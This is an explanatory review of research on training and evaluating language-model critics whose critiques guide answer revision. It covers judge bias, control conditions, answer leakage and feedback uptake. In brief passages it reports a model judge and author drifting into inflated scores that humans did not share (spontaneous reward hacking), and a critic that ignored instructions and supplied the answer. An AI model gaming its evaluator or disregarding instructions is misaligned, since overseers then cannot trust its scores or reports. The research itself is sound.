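Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, developed a training method called RCO (refinement-oriented critique optimization). It rewards a critique according to how often a judge prefers the revisions that follow from it. They call this the critique utility:

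critique utility = P(the judge prefers y′ to y₀)

Here y₀ is the initial answer and y′ is a revision the reviser writes after reading the critique. To estimate the probability, the reviser writes five revisions per critique, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each one with the initial answer once in each order. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Six wins, two ties and two losses would average to a utility of 0.7.

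The tasks were dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and coding. Yu and colleagues trained five small critics and tested them on 2,500 new prompts, this time with GPT-4 as the judge. Training raised the utility of the best critic, Llama 3 8B, from 75.8% to 84.3%, and GPT-4's average rating of the revised answers from 6.33 to 6.62 out of 10. The initial answers averaged 5.25.

A utility above 50% does not show that a critique helped, because GPT-4 preferred the revisions 72.6% of the time even when the revisers received no critique. Critiques from the untrained Llama 3 8B scored only about three points higher than no critique, and those from the untrained Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower, at 70.8%.

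The mathematics results allow a rough comparison with an answer key, because Yu and colleagues also report accuracy on the two datasets that supplied the test questions. Suppose a judge cared only about the final answer. It would prefer every repaired answer, reject every damaged one and declare a tie otherwise. The utility would then depend only on the gain in accuracy:

critique utility = 50% + gain / 2

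Before revision, the average accuracy on the two datasets was 29.6%. After revision, the results were:

| Critic | Accuracy | Utility if only correctness counted | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 41.7% | 56.1% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on a judge's preferences between critiques | 41.4% | 55.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with RCO | 51.6% | 61.0% | 76.2% |
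| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 56.5% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

The actual utilities are 8 to 15 points higher than correctness alone would explain. Some of this gap may be justified, since a revision can make a correct answer clearer or bring a wrong one closer to the truth. But the judge's preferences also make the critics harder to rank. The RCO critic and the 70B model have the same utility, although the 70B model's critiques led to accuracy about five points higher. The accuracy figures may cover more questions than the preferences do, so small differences in the table mean little.

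Yu and colleagues also had three doctoral students compare critiques and revisions for 200 initial answers. The students preferred the revisions based on the RCO critic's critiques in 49.0% of cases, and those based on the untrained Llama 3 8B's critiques in 26.5%. In question answering, where training had raised GPT-4's preference the most, the students slightly favored the untrained critic, by 17 answers to 15. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't confirm GPT-4's preference.

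The same check directly supports the premise that revisions are easier to judge than critiques. Any two students agreed on which revision was better 73.5% to 79.5% of the time, but on which critique was better only 58.5% to 63% of the time. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, but students who disagree this often about critiques can't all be judging them reliably.

The choice of judge during training usually made little difference. Yu and colleagues repeated the training with six other judges, and five led to utilities of about 82% to 85%. The exception, PairRM, led to 77.5%. It picked the better answer only 54.2% of the time on a standard test, little better than chance. However, GPT-4 scored all the critics, so the experiment can't detect a bias that GPT-4 shares with the training judges.

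### Improved, unchanged or degraded

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) separates harmful revisions from harmless ones, which a preference rate doesn't do. Its system writes criteria tailored to the answer, such as whether each step follows from the one before. For each criterion, it scores the answer from 0 to 5, explains the score, suggests a change and rewrites the answer. GPT-5 then scores the initial and revised answers on that criterion. The score improved in 73.17% of cases, stayed the same in 20.11% and fell in 6.72%.

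Adding the first two figures gives what Du and colleagues call the non-degradation rate, 93.28%. A system that returned every answer unchanged would score 100%, so this rate can be high because the revisions change little. Among the models in the paper, the untrained Qwen2.5-32B had the highest rate, 95.68%, but at least 21.9% of its revisions left the score unchanged. Some unchanged scores are harmless, though, because an answer that already has 5 out of 5 can't improve.

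A revision can also improve on one criterion and get worse on another. One that explains the train problem more clearly but divides wrongly could still count as improved on clarity. Most of the questions involve mathematics or reasoning, and many have known answers, so checking revisions against an answer key could catch such cases.

GPT-5 also wrote the revised answers that the system learned to imitate. Two models from other developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked the scores in the training data, but only GPT-5 judged the final revisions. The trained system improved 73.17% of cases, compared with 69.49% for the same model without this training. Part of that small difference may come from learning to write in a style that GPT-5 scores highly.

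Du and colleagues have evidence that the critique contributes to better revisions. They trained a smaller version of their model to rewrite answers without first writing a score, a reason and a suggestion. It improved the answer in 62.35% of cases, compared with 73.54% for a version of the same size that wrote all three.

As with accuracy, the effect of revision depends on how good the initial answers are. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), human experts rated a model's answers to work-related questions before and after refinement. The weakest answers gained up to 4 points out of 10, while those first rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average, because the revisions restructured them needlessly and made them less specific. Some of this drop would happen without revision, since an answer with an unusually high rating is likely to get a lower one the next time.

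### Verified and rated results in one study

*EnGRICH* tests the same critics on tasks with and without an answer key. MATH-500 has known answers and HumanEval+ has unit tests, but the 500 hard prompts from Arena-Hard need a judge. GPT-5.5 compares each Arena-Hard answer with a fixed answer by an older model, o3-mini, twice, with the order of the two answers swapped.

For each question, a fixed model writes eight answers. The critic picks two of them through head-to-head comparisons and writes a critique of the pair. The fixed model then uses the critique to edit the pair into one final answer. The reported gain is the score of this final answer minus the score of an answer that the fixed model wrote directly.

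The critic trained with the paper's method led to larger gains than its three competitors on all three test sets. Its gains reached about 6 points in mathematics and coding and about 4 on Arena-Hard. The same critic therefore ranked first under the judge as under the answer key and the unit tests, which is encouraging for rated scores.

But the gain includes the effect of selection, so a critic that is good at picking answers could win on all three test sets even if its critiques were useless. Giving every critic the same two answers would remove this advantage.

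### How a judge can mislead

A critique can always ask for more detail, and a revision that supplies it will usually be longer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which compares model judges' evaluations of medical answers to the same question, reports that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average in one set of questions, and up to 3 places higher in longer conversations. Longer answers may be more useful, so these figures are not a pure measure of bias.

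Not all judges prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from content by using 50 pairs in which one answer is a padded version of the other. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers. It also chose a complete answer over a truncated one 96% of the time, so it could recognize useful detail.

A judge that takes part in the revision is a more serious problem. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. Another copy of GPT-3.5 critiqued and scored each draft, and human readers with a background in the humanities scored the drafts using the same rubric. The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

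The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones depended on how much context the author and the judge shared, not simply on their being the same model. When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was clear when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. The effect was weaker in GPT-4, whose revisions human readers did come to rate more highly, and it may differ in the models of 2026.

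In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), a model judge critiqued patent drafts and scored them from 1 to 10. Over four rounds, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when the reviser received the critiques, and to 6.33 when the reviser was only asked to improve the draft. The critiques accounted for 0.38 points of the 1.28-point rise, as scored by the same judge that wrote them.

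A patent attorney then scored 22 drafts independently. The judge's overall scores were on average 1.85 points higher than the attorney's, but a constant excess would cancel out when comparing a draft before and after revision. The judge's scores for the strength of the patent claims, which define what the patent protects, are more worrying because they had almost no correlation with the attorney's (0.10). For the quality of the figures, the correlation was 0.83. Higher scores from this judge are therefore decent evidence of better figures but hardly any evidence of stronger claims.

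### Checking the judge

The simplest precaution is a blind comparison. The judge sees both answers in both orders, but doesn't see the critique or the earlier rounds and isn't told which answer is the revision. This should prevent the kind of drift that Pan and colleagues found. It doesn't prevent bias from length or polish, which the judge can still see.

Researchers can measure a judge's biases. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o polishes both answers, or makes the worse one about 50% longer without adding content. A correction benchmark could similarly pad the initial answers and record how often the judge prefers the padded versions. If the judge preferred them 65% of the time, a critique utility of 70% would be little better than the result of padding alone.

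A second judge from another developer can reveal biases peculiar to one family of models, but if the two judges share a bias, their agreement proves little. Critiques from the judge's own family don't always lead to higher scores. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the grader was GPT-OSS-120B, yet critiques by a Qwen model led to higher scores than critiques by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in every matched comparison.

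Human spot checks are the best safeguard, but they are usually small. With 40 answers per task, as in the check by Yu and colleagues, a preference rate has a margin of error of about 15 points. Length may also influence people's judgments. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human judges preferred the better of two texts 66.9% of the time, but the better text was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Such comparisons can't separate the effect of quality from that of length, so a spot check is more informative if the initial answer and the revision are about equally long.

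## Whether the critique caused the correction

A correction score overrates a critic if the reviser could have fixed the answer alone, and underrates it if the reviser ignores a correct critique. In several recent experiments, revisers improved about half as much without any critique as they did with one. In another experiment, a team of models changed its answer after only a third of the useful critiques it received.

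### Four control conditions

Researchers can test what a critique contributes by replacing it with something else while keeping the reviser and the initial answers the same. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, using WritingBench, a set of writing tasks scored by a model. The reviser was the small model Qwen3-8B, and the critic was a copy they had trained to write useful critiques. The initial answers averaged 72.33 points.

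| What the reviser received | Gain | Explanation that this condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| No critique, only a request to improve the answer | 0.97 | A second attempt is enough |
| A generic critique, the same for every answer | 1.01 | General advice about clarity, relevance and so on is enough |
| A critique of a different answer | 0.55 | Any text in the style of this critic is enough |
| The matched critique | 2.78 | |

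The matched critique beat the strongest control by 1.77 points (2.78 − 1.01), so about 64% of its gain depended on content specific to that answer. The reviser could have achieved the other 36% with the generic critique. Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for these gains, but in a related test the average score of Qwen3-8B's first answers varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, so a difference of 1.77 is unlikely to be chance. The 0.04-point difference between the first two controls is smaller than that variation, so it isn't meaningful.

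The reviser did worse with a mismatched critique than with none, probably because it tried to follow advice that didn't fit. If the mismatched critique had been the only control, the matched critique would have appeared to contribute 2.23 points instead of 1.77. The mismatched critique is still a useful check on the judge. If critiques worked only by making the reviser write more, and the judge rewarded length, mismatched critiques should have raised the score too.

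When answers are simply right or wrong, the generic critique should give the same verdict as the real one, because the verdict alone helps a reviser who can trust it. In FeedbackEval, a bare statement like "Wrong" led to more repairs than a model's unaided reviews. The control for "Wrong, recheck the division" should therefore be "Wrong", since a request to improve the answer would be too weak.

A further control removes the initial answer as well. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) used it to study how models revise each other's drafts without critiques. GPT-4o-mini answered 33.3% of the GPQA science questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 87.4% when Gemini Flash, a stronger model, revised those answers, but Gemini Flash got 89.9% right when it answered the questions from scratch, so the gain doesn't show that the drafts helped.

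On programming problems, Ning and colleagues found that the stronger model wrote better programs when it started from an empty template than when it started from the weaker model's draft. This complicates the control without a critique, because a bad initial answer can mislead the reviser. A critique that said "ignore this and start again" might beat the control only because it stopped the draft from misleading the reviser.

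### How much revisers improve without critiques

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, ran a larger comparison on tasks with a verifier. Thirteen open models each had up to ten attempts at a problem. After a wrong attempt, the model received a request to correct its solution, a critique it had written itself, or a critique by another model. These are the average gains in percentage points between the first attempt and the tenth:

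| Task | No critique | Own critiques | Best critic for each reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini (puzzles with unfamiliar rules) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |

Without critiques, the revisers achieved 43% to 56% of the gain they made with their best critic. The true share may be a little higher, because the researchers picked each reviser's best critic after seeing the results. The results on a fourth set of tasks, grid puzzles, are hard to interpret because one model solved 10.5% of them on its first attempt in the condition without critiques and about 53% in the other two, although the conditions should have been identical up to that point.

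The averages hide cases where critiques did harm. On Omni-MATH, GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with its own critiques and 14.3 without them, whereas Qwen3.5-9B gained 53.1 with its own critiques and 24.6 without. A positive gain therefore doesn't show whether critiques helped or hurt. These gains also can't reflect revisions that turn a correct answer into a wrong one, because the verifier ended each run at the first correct answer.

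Strong revisers need less help with some kinds of mistake. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each of 2,000 answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. It also wrote feedback of the kind a user might give. Two revisers then tried to improve the answers with and without the feedback:

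| Reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 points |

A correction score would rate the feedback highest when Gemini was the reviser, although the feedback contributed almost four times as much to Qwen's revisions as to Gemini's. Gemini may have had an unfair advantage, since it had planted the errors. But the pattern was similar for feedback from real conversations, where Gemini improved from 70% to 89% and Qwen from 26% to 53%.

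Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a judge can get the comparison with the control wrong. In the cases where Gemini had fixed the planted error only with feedback, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the repaired answer over the unrepaired one only 54.6% of the time. Over all the planted errors, it preferred Gemini's revisions without feedback to those with feedback, by 37.8% to 27.2%, with the rest ties, so a researcher relying on this judge would have concluded that the feedback made answers worse.

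This is probably because a judge that can't find an error can't tell that it has been fixed. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time for errors it had been able to fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix. Showing the judge the feedback would help, but the comparison would no longer be blind.

### Scoring the critique and the revision together

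Kim and colleagues chose to show the judge everything. Their TAISCORE, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score, comes from a judge that reads the task, the initial answer, the critique and the revised answer. The judge first gives four separate scores:

- Validity: whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness and suggests a specific change.
- Adherence: whether the reviser follows the critique.
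- Targeted improvement: whether the answer gets better in the respect that the critique addressed.
- Faithfulness: whether the critique and the revision still fit the original task.

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called the TAISCORE. It chooses this score directly instead of using a formula to combine the four.

In the train problem, where the initial answer was 75 km/h instead of 72, a TAISCORE judge would probably treat these three cases as follows:

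| Critique | What the reviser does | Correction score | Likely TAISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong, recheck the division" | Rechecks it and gets 72 | 1 | High |
| "Wrong, the units should be m/s" | Ignores the remark, divides again and gets 72 | 1 | Low |
| "Wrong, recheck the division" | Ignores the advice and keeps 75 | 0 | Low |

TAISCORE removes the undeserved credit in the second case. It doesn't restore the missing credit in the third, because it is meant to reward critiques that work with a particular reviser. It also can't detect an unnecessary critique; only a control condition can. If the reviser would have noticed the bad division anyway, the judge still sees a real weakness, a reviser who followed the advice and an improvement.

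Kim and colleagues used TAISCORE to train a critic and compared it with two critics trained on simpler rewards. One reward was a judge's rating of the critique by itself. The other was a judge's opinion of whether the revised answer was better than the initial one, which it gave without seeing the critique. They also tested gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model, without any extra training. The same reviser then worked with each critic:

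| Critic | Gain | Gain beyond the generic critique |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Trained on the quality of the critique | 1.90 | 0.89 |
| Trained on the improvement of the answer | 2.11 | 1.10 |
| Trained on TAISCORE | 2.78 | 1.77 |

Subtracting the control can't change the ranking here, since all four critics had the same reviser and initial answers, but it does change the ratios between their gains. The TAISCORE critic's gain is 1.9 times that of gpt-oss-120B before the subtraction and 3.7 times after it.

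The advantage over the critic trained on improvement may also come simply from TAISCORE's finer scale. During training, each critic wrote four critiques of the same answer and learned from the differences between their rewards. The improvement reward had only three values: 1 for a better answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a worse one. If all four revisions were better than the initial answer, all four critiques got the same reward and the critic learned nothing from them. This may have happened often, because judges tend to prefer even revisions made without a critique. TAISCORE can give such critiques different rewards.

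The difference between the rewards shrank in a later test. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on revisions based on each critic's critiques, then had it answer WritingBench tasks directly. The model scored 75.96 after training with the TAISCORE critic, 75.63 with the critic trained on improvement and 75.18 with the critic trained on critique quality. Before training, a judge removed every revision that it didn't prefer to the initial answer, which may have evened out the three sets of training data.

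All the TAISCORE rewards came from gpt-oss-120B, so Kim and colleagues checked them with a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Both judges scored four critiques and their revisions for each of 200 tasks. Their top choices overlapped on 89.5% of the tasks, though ties for first place make overlap more likely. When both judges scored two candidates differently, they agreed on which was better 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores therefore aren't peculiar to one judge, but both judges could make the same mistake about what caused an improvement.

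People also compared answers to 50 writing tasks. They preferred the model trained with the TAISCORE critic to the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques by 35 to 7, with 7 ties. Nobody ran a human comparison with the other two trained critics, so the evidence that TAISCORE is better than the simpler rewards comes entirely from model judges.

### When the critique contains the answer

A matched critique can beat every control just by stating the correct answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had this problem with one of the critics they tested in *DeepCritic*. Despite instructions, it kept working until it reached the correct answer, so they marked its revision results as biased and reported them separately.

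Whether such leakage is a fault depends on what the score is for. Someone who only wants the right answer could have asked the critic directly, so it makes sense to compare the correction score with the critic's own accuracy. If the correction score is no higher, the initial answer and the reviser did not improve accuracy.

Leakage matters more for human oversight. A person who can't solve the problem now has two conflicting answers and still needs a reason to trust one of them. That person can check a statement like "75 times 2.5 is 187.5". Training a critic on corrections also becomes less useful if the critic learns to dictate answers, since dictating answers can't help with problems the critic can't solve.

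Sometimes the answer can't be removed from a critique without removing the criticism too. If the only mistake is in the last step, the most precise correction of that step is the answer itself. In one of the grid puzzles that Cupiał and colleagues used, the critic was instructed not to reveal the solution, but it told the reviser exactly how to rotate each of the four parts of the pattern. The reviser still had to draw the grid, but the critic had done nearly all of the reasoning.

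Researchers have tried several ways to limit leakage:

- *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) searches hints for the exact answer. It reports leakage rates close to zero for most languages.
- Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, replace the final answer with the word "masked" wherever a program finds it, and leave the intermediate steps alone.
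- Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Be My Tutor*, remove direct statements of the answer before one model's feedback reaches another.
- Cupiał and colleagues had a model check critiques for information that made the problem trivial. It flagged at most 5% of them.

RealCritic's check for critiques that start by solving the problem would miss a critique that starts by pointing out the error but still states the answer.

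Even a 5% leak rate is high when a reviser gets many critiques of the same problem. If leaks were independent, nine critiques would have about a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of including at least one leak. Cupiał and colleagues also found that giving critics the correct answer raised the revisers' final accuracy on Linguini from 19.5% to 46.3%. Better diagnoses may explain most of that increase, but leaks could explain part of it.

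Searching for the exact answer also misses hints. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 222 pieces of feedback on multiple-choice biology questions and told it not to reveal the answers. None stated the answer outright, but 29 gave it away indirectly. One explained how several causes and effects belong together, which left only one possible option. More than half of the 29 came from two styles, one that gave concrete steps and another that covered every part of the reasoning. A strict filter would therefore tend to remove the most detailed critiques.

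The revisers in this experiment were 321 high school students. Furuhashi and colleagues excluded the 29 pieces of leaking feedback from their analysis to measure the effect of the feedback's style separately from the effect of giving away the answer. Their results with and without the exclusion imply that students' next answers were right about 51% of the time after leaking feedback and 54% after the rest. The leaks were more common with some questions than others, so they may still have helped, but the results show that a reviser can fail to use even a hint that leaves only one option.

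Excluding critiques also changes which questions remain. With feedback that highlighted keywords, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 58.2% after the exclusion, and its disadvantage compared with plain feedback was no longer statistically significant. Masking avoids this problem because every question stays in the test. Researchers could run the reviser once with the original critique and once with the answer masked, and the difference in accuracy would measure how much the stated answer contributed.

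### Correct critiques that change nothing

*Precise but Uncoupled* measures how often a team of models acts on a correct critique. It compares two kinds of team, a pipeline and a group discussion, on 4,181 Omni-MATH problems, with gpt-oss-120B in every role. In the pipeline, one model plans, a second solves the problem, and a third reviews the solution and can send it back. In the group discussion, three models criticize and revise a shared answer, and all three must approve it. Both teams can try again after submitting a wrong answer.

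| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Answer changed after a useful critique | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate guided by the reviewer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answer kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline is clearly better on the first row, which measures the quality of the critics' verdicts, but the group discussion is better on repairs and final accuracy. A correction score for the pipeline's reviewer would be low largely because the solver kept its old answer after two-thirds of the useful critiques.

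Uptake is unlikely to explain the whole gap in repairs. The pipeline made no attempt to fix 48.8% of the wrong answers it started with, tried and failed on 40.2%, and repaired 11.0%. The group made no attempt to fix 26.2% of its wrong answers, tried and failed on 48.1%, and repaired 25.7%. The pipeline therefore repaired 21% of the answers it tried to fix, and the group repaired 35%. If the pipeline had tried as often as the group but with its own success rate, it would have repaired about 16% of its wrong answers, which closes only a third of the gap.

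The comparison can't isolate one cause because the teams differ in too many ways. The group has several critics instead of one, lets all of them see and rewrite the current answer, and requires unanimous approval. It also generates about 50% more text per problem. Its high rate of changes comes partly from its rules, which let a member replace the shared answer. The teams also start with different wrong answers, and the group's may have been easier to correct.

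Two variants of the pipeline come closer to a controlled experiment:

| Pipeline | Wrong first answers neglected | Answer changed after a useful critique | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 33.6% | 85.2% |
| Solver must acknowledge the critique | 79.2% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Critique placed directly in the solver's working text | 69.8% | 22.7% | 86.3% |

Forcing the solver to acknowledge the critique made matters worse. The solver could comply by writing that it had read the critique, then submit the same answer. Placing the critique directly in the working text worked better, which the paper treats as evidence that a more direct presentation increases uptake. But compared with the original pipeline, uptake fell while final accuracy rose by about a point, so the link between the two is evidently not simple.

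In a smaller replication with Gemma 3 27B, the pipeline's reviewer again gave more accurate warnings (88.1% against 72.2%), and its solver again changed far fewer answers after useful critiques (9.2% against 74.2%). But the overall ranking of the methods by accuracy changed.

High uptake is harmful when the critique is wrong, as the false-alarm figures show. Byeon and colleagues measured this with models that specialized in different sciences. They compared feedback from models that were close to the best available in both subjects with feedback from models that weren't. The weaker models' feedback turned correct answers into wrong ones 2.4 times as often. Ignoring some critiques may therefore be sensible, especially if the reviser is better at the subject than its critic.

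### Resistance to correct feedback

Jiang and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by making the feedback as good as possible. They gave their critic, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. The revisers, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models, received up to ten rounds of feedback on each wrong answer. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then leveled off below the level the researchers estimated the revisers would reach by using all the good feedback. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, even the best models remained 15 to 25 points below that estimate.

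The feedback still helped a great deal. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5% with feedback, compared with 85.9% when told only that its answers were wrong. The 85.9% is surprisingly low because GPQA questions have four options, so a model that ruled out each rejected option would get every question right by its fourth attempt. On similar multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues saw models return to the same one or two options even after learning that they were wrong.

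They also had a model, o4-mini, classify the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. Depending on the task and the version, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to the reviser not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the others to poor feedback. People agreed with its labels 96% of the time. These percentages cover only the problems where ten rounds of feedback had failed, so they don't measure how common resistance is overall. Some also rest on very few problems. The GPQA figures for one version of Claude, 85.7% and 14.3%, could come from as few as seven.

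Jiang and colleagues call the phenomenon "feedback friction", but their main category combines two failures. Some revisers ignore the feedback, and others try to follow it but make another mistake. To reduce the first failure, they sampled 25 answers per round and discarded those the reviser had already tried. This raised accuracy but didn't close the gap. The second failure seems likely in a task where models had to multiply five-digit numbers under unfamiliar rules. None got more than 20% right. Some of the feedback was also poor, which lowered the highest score they could be expected to reach, but they fell short of that too. Under a correction score, both failures would count against the critic. Checking whether the answer changed separates them only partly, because a reviser can follow good advice and still arrive at the same wrong number.

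## How the score changes with the reviser

Using the same reviser for every critic makes their scores comparable, but the scores then measure how useful the critiques were to that one model. A different reviser could change both the gaps between critics' scores and their ranking.

### Revisers that are too weak or too strong

Suppose that critic A gives correct advice on 80% of the wrong answers and critic B on 50%. The reviser repairs a share u of the wrong answers without any help. It repairs the others only if the advice is correct and it manages to carry it out, which it does for a share e of them. If q is the share of answers on which the critic's advice is correct, then:

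repair rate = u + (1 − u) × q × e

| Reviser | u | e | Repair rate with A | Repair rate with B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 3 points |
| Medium | 20% | 75% | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Strong | 90% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

The critics are the same in every row. With 100 wrong answers, an 18-point gap is easy to detect, but a 3-point gap could easily be chance. In this model, A always scores higher than B. The order could change only if e differed between the critics, for instance because A's advice is harder to follow.

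Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, measured how well 19 models revise text when given perfect feedback. The texts had to meet requirements such as an exact word count, and a program listed every remaining violation. After up to eight revisions, the average success rate was 17.4% for the weakest model and 99.8% for the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that difference comes from the first drafts, so the researchers also gave pairs of models the same drafts. Llama 3.1 8B met the length requirements in 85.4% of cases when revising drafts by GLM-4 9B, while GLM-4 9B met them in 8.3% when revising the same drafts. A perfect critic could therefore get either score, depending on the reviser.

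Some revisers barely respond to advice. When the program asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for anything from 10 fewer words to 20 more, the median change in length was zero. Size is also a poor guide to a reviser's skill. Llama 3.1 8B had an average success rate of 75.8%, compared with 56.0% for the much larger Qwen3 32B.

Results from Xi and colleagues show how a strong reviser can hide differences between critics. They trained the same 7B model as a critic in four different ways and tried the resulting critics with three revisers on competition mathematics:

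| Reviser | Accuracy before revision | Gains with the four critics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 6.1, 6.6, 8.1 and 12.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1% | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.6% | 1.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 2.0 points |

The best critic led the worst by 6.6 points with the first reviser and by about one point with the others. The last two rows use a 500-problem subset of the test, so one point is only five problems.

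Differences between critics can be hard to see even when most of the reviser's initial answers are wrong. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, the DeepSeek reviser started at 21.6% and gained between 7.4 and 8.8 points with every critic. But three of the critics had verdict scores between 21% and 24%, about what a critic would get by approving every answer. The reviser probably made most of these gains just by trying again.

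### Varying the size of each model

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested how much the size of each model matters. They varied the model in one role at a time across six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, while 32B models filled the other two roles. The table gives the difference between the best and worst score in each series. The last column compares the smallest critic with no critique, averaged over different sizes of the other models.

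| Task | Initial answers | Critic | Reviser | Gain from smallest critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting Planning | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 to 10.3 |
| News summaries | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 to 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 7.9 to 8.0 |
| Making programs faster | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 to 11.1 |
| Missing story sentences | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 to 4.0 |

The figures are percentage points, except for the story task, where GPT-4 rated the answers. The critic's size mattered least on every task. This was also true with Gemma 3, but in that case the model that wrote the initial answers mattered more than the reviser on three of the five tasks.

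Much of the range in scores across revisers comes from small models that made answers worse. In 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revised answers were worse than the initial ones. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases where the 0.6B reviser had made an answer worse and the 32B reviser had done better with the same critique. In 41 of them, the small reviser changed parts of the answer that were already correct, even though the critique wasn't misleading.

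On four of the five tasks, adding the smallest critic helped more than replacing the worst critic with the best. The comparison is rough because the last column averages over smaller models in the other roles. The baseline is also a reviser with no critique, so the experiment doesn't show whether a generic critique would have helped as much.

### Similar critics or an insensitive score

The small differences between critics may mean that large and small critics write critiques of similar quality, or that the score fails to detect real differences between them.

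Yang and colleagues took samples of 50 critiques from each of the smallest and largest critics and rated each critique on a scale of 1 to 5. A critique scored 3 or more if it wasn't misleading. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's critiques and 70% of the largest critic's met this standard. This difference of three critiques could easily be chance. The largest critic's main advantage was finding more of the errors.

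In one example, a schedule gives Ronald 60 minutes instead of the required 75 and starts Nancy's meeting at 10:50, although she isn't free until 11:15. The small critic identified only the error in Ronald's meeting, while the large one identified both. Suppose the reviser follows the small critic's advice literally, lengthening Ronald's meeting by 15 minutes and starting Nancy's 15 minutes later, at 11:05. That is still too early, and the schedule gets no credit because the task requires every constraint to hold. A strong reviser might correct the second error without being told about it, and both critiques would then get full marks.

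A misleading critique can also score well if a strong reviser ignores it. This happened in the other nine of the 50 cases, where the small reviser followed the critique and the large one didn't. The sample included only cases where the large reviser did better, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The critic's size also had little effect when 8B or 14B models filled the other two roles, so the strength of the 32B reviser can't fully explain why the effect was small.

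Correction scores can differ widely between critiques even with a single reviser. *CIVER* (2026) reports a test in which one fixed coding agent tried to resolve 121 software issues. It resolved 93% with accurate reviews, about 61% with no review and about 53% with false reviews. The Qwen3 critics therefore most likely scored close together because their critiques were fairly similar and the reviser made little use of the extra errors the larger critics found. Each model could also write only 700 tokens, roughly 500 words, which may have limited what a large critic could add.

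### Swapping the critic or the reviser

Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,000 writing tasks before they trained any critics. They replaced a small critic with a larger one while keeping the reviser and the initial answers the same. Judges rated the critiques by themselves, how closely the reviser followed them, and how much the answers improved. These are the changes on a 10-point scale:

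| Reviser | Change of critic | Critique rating | Adherence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8B to 32B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B to 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
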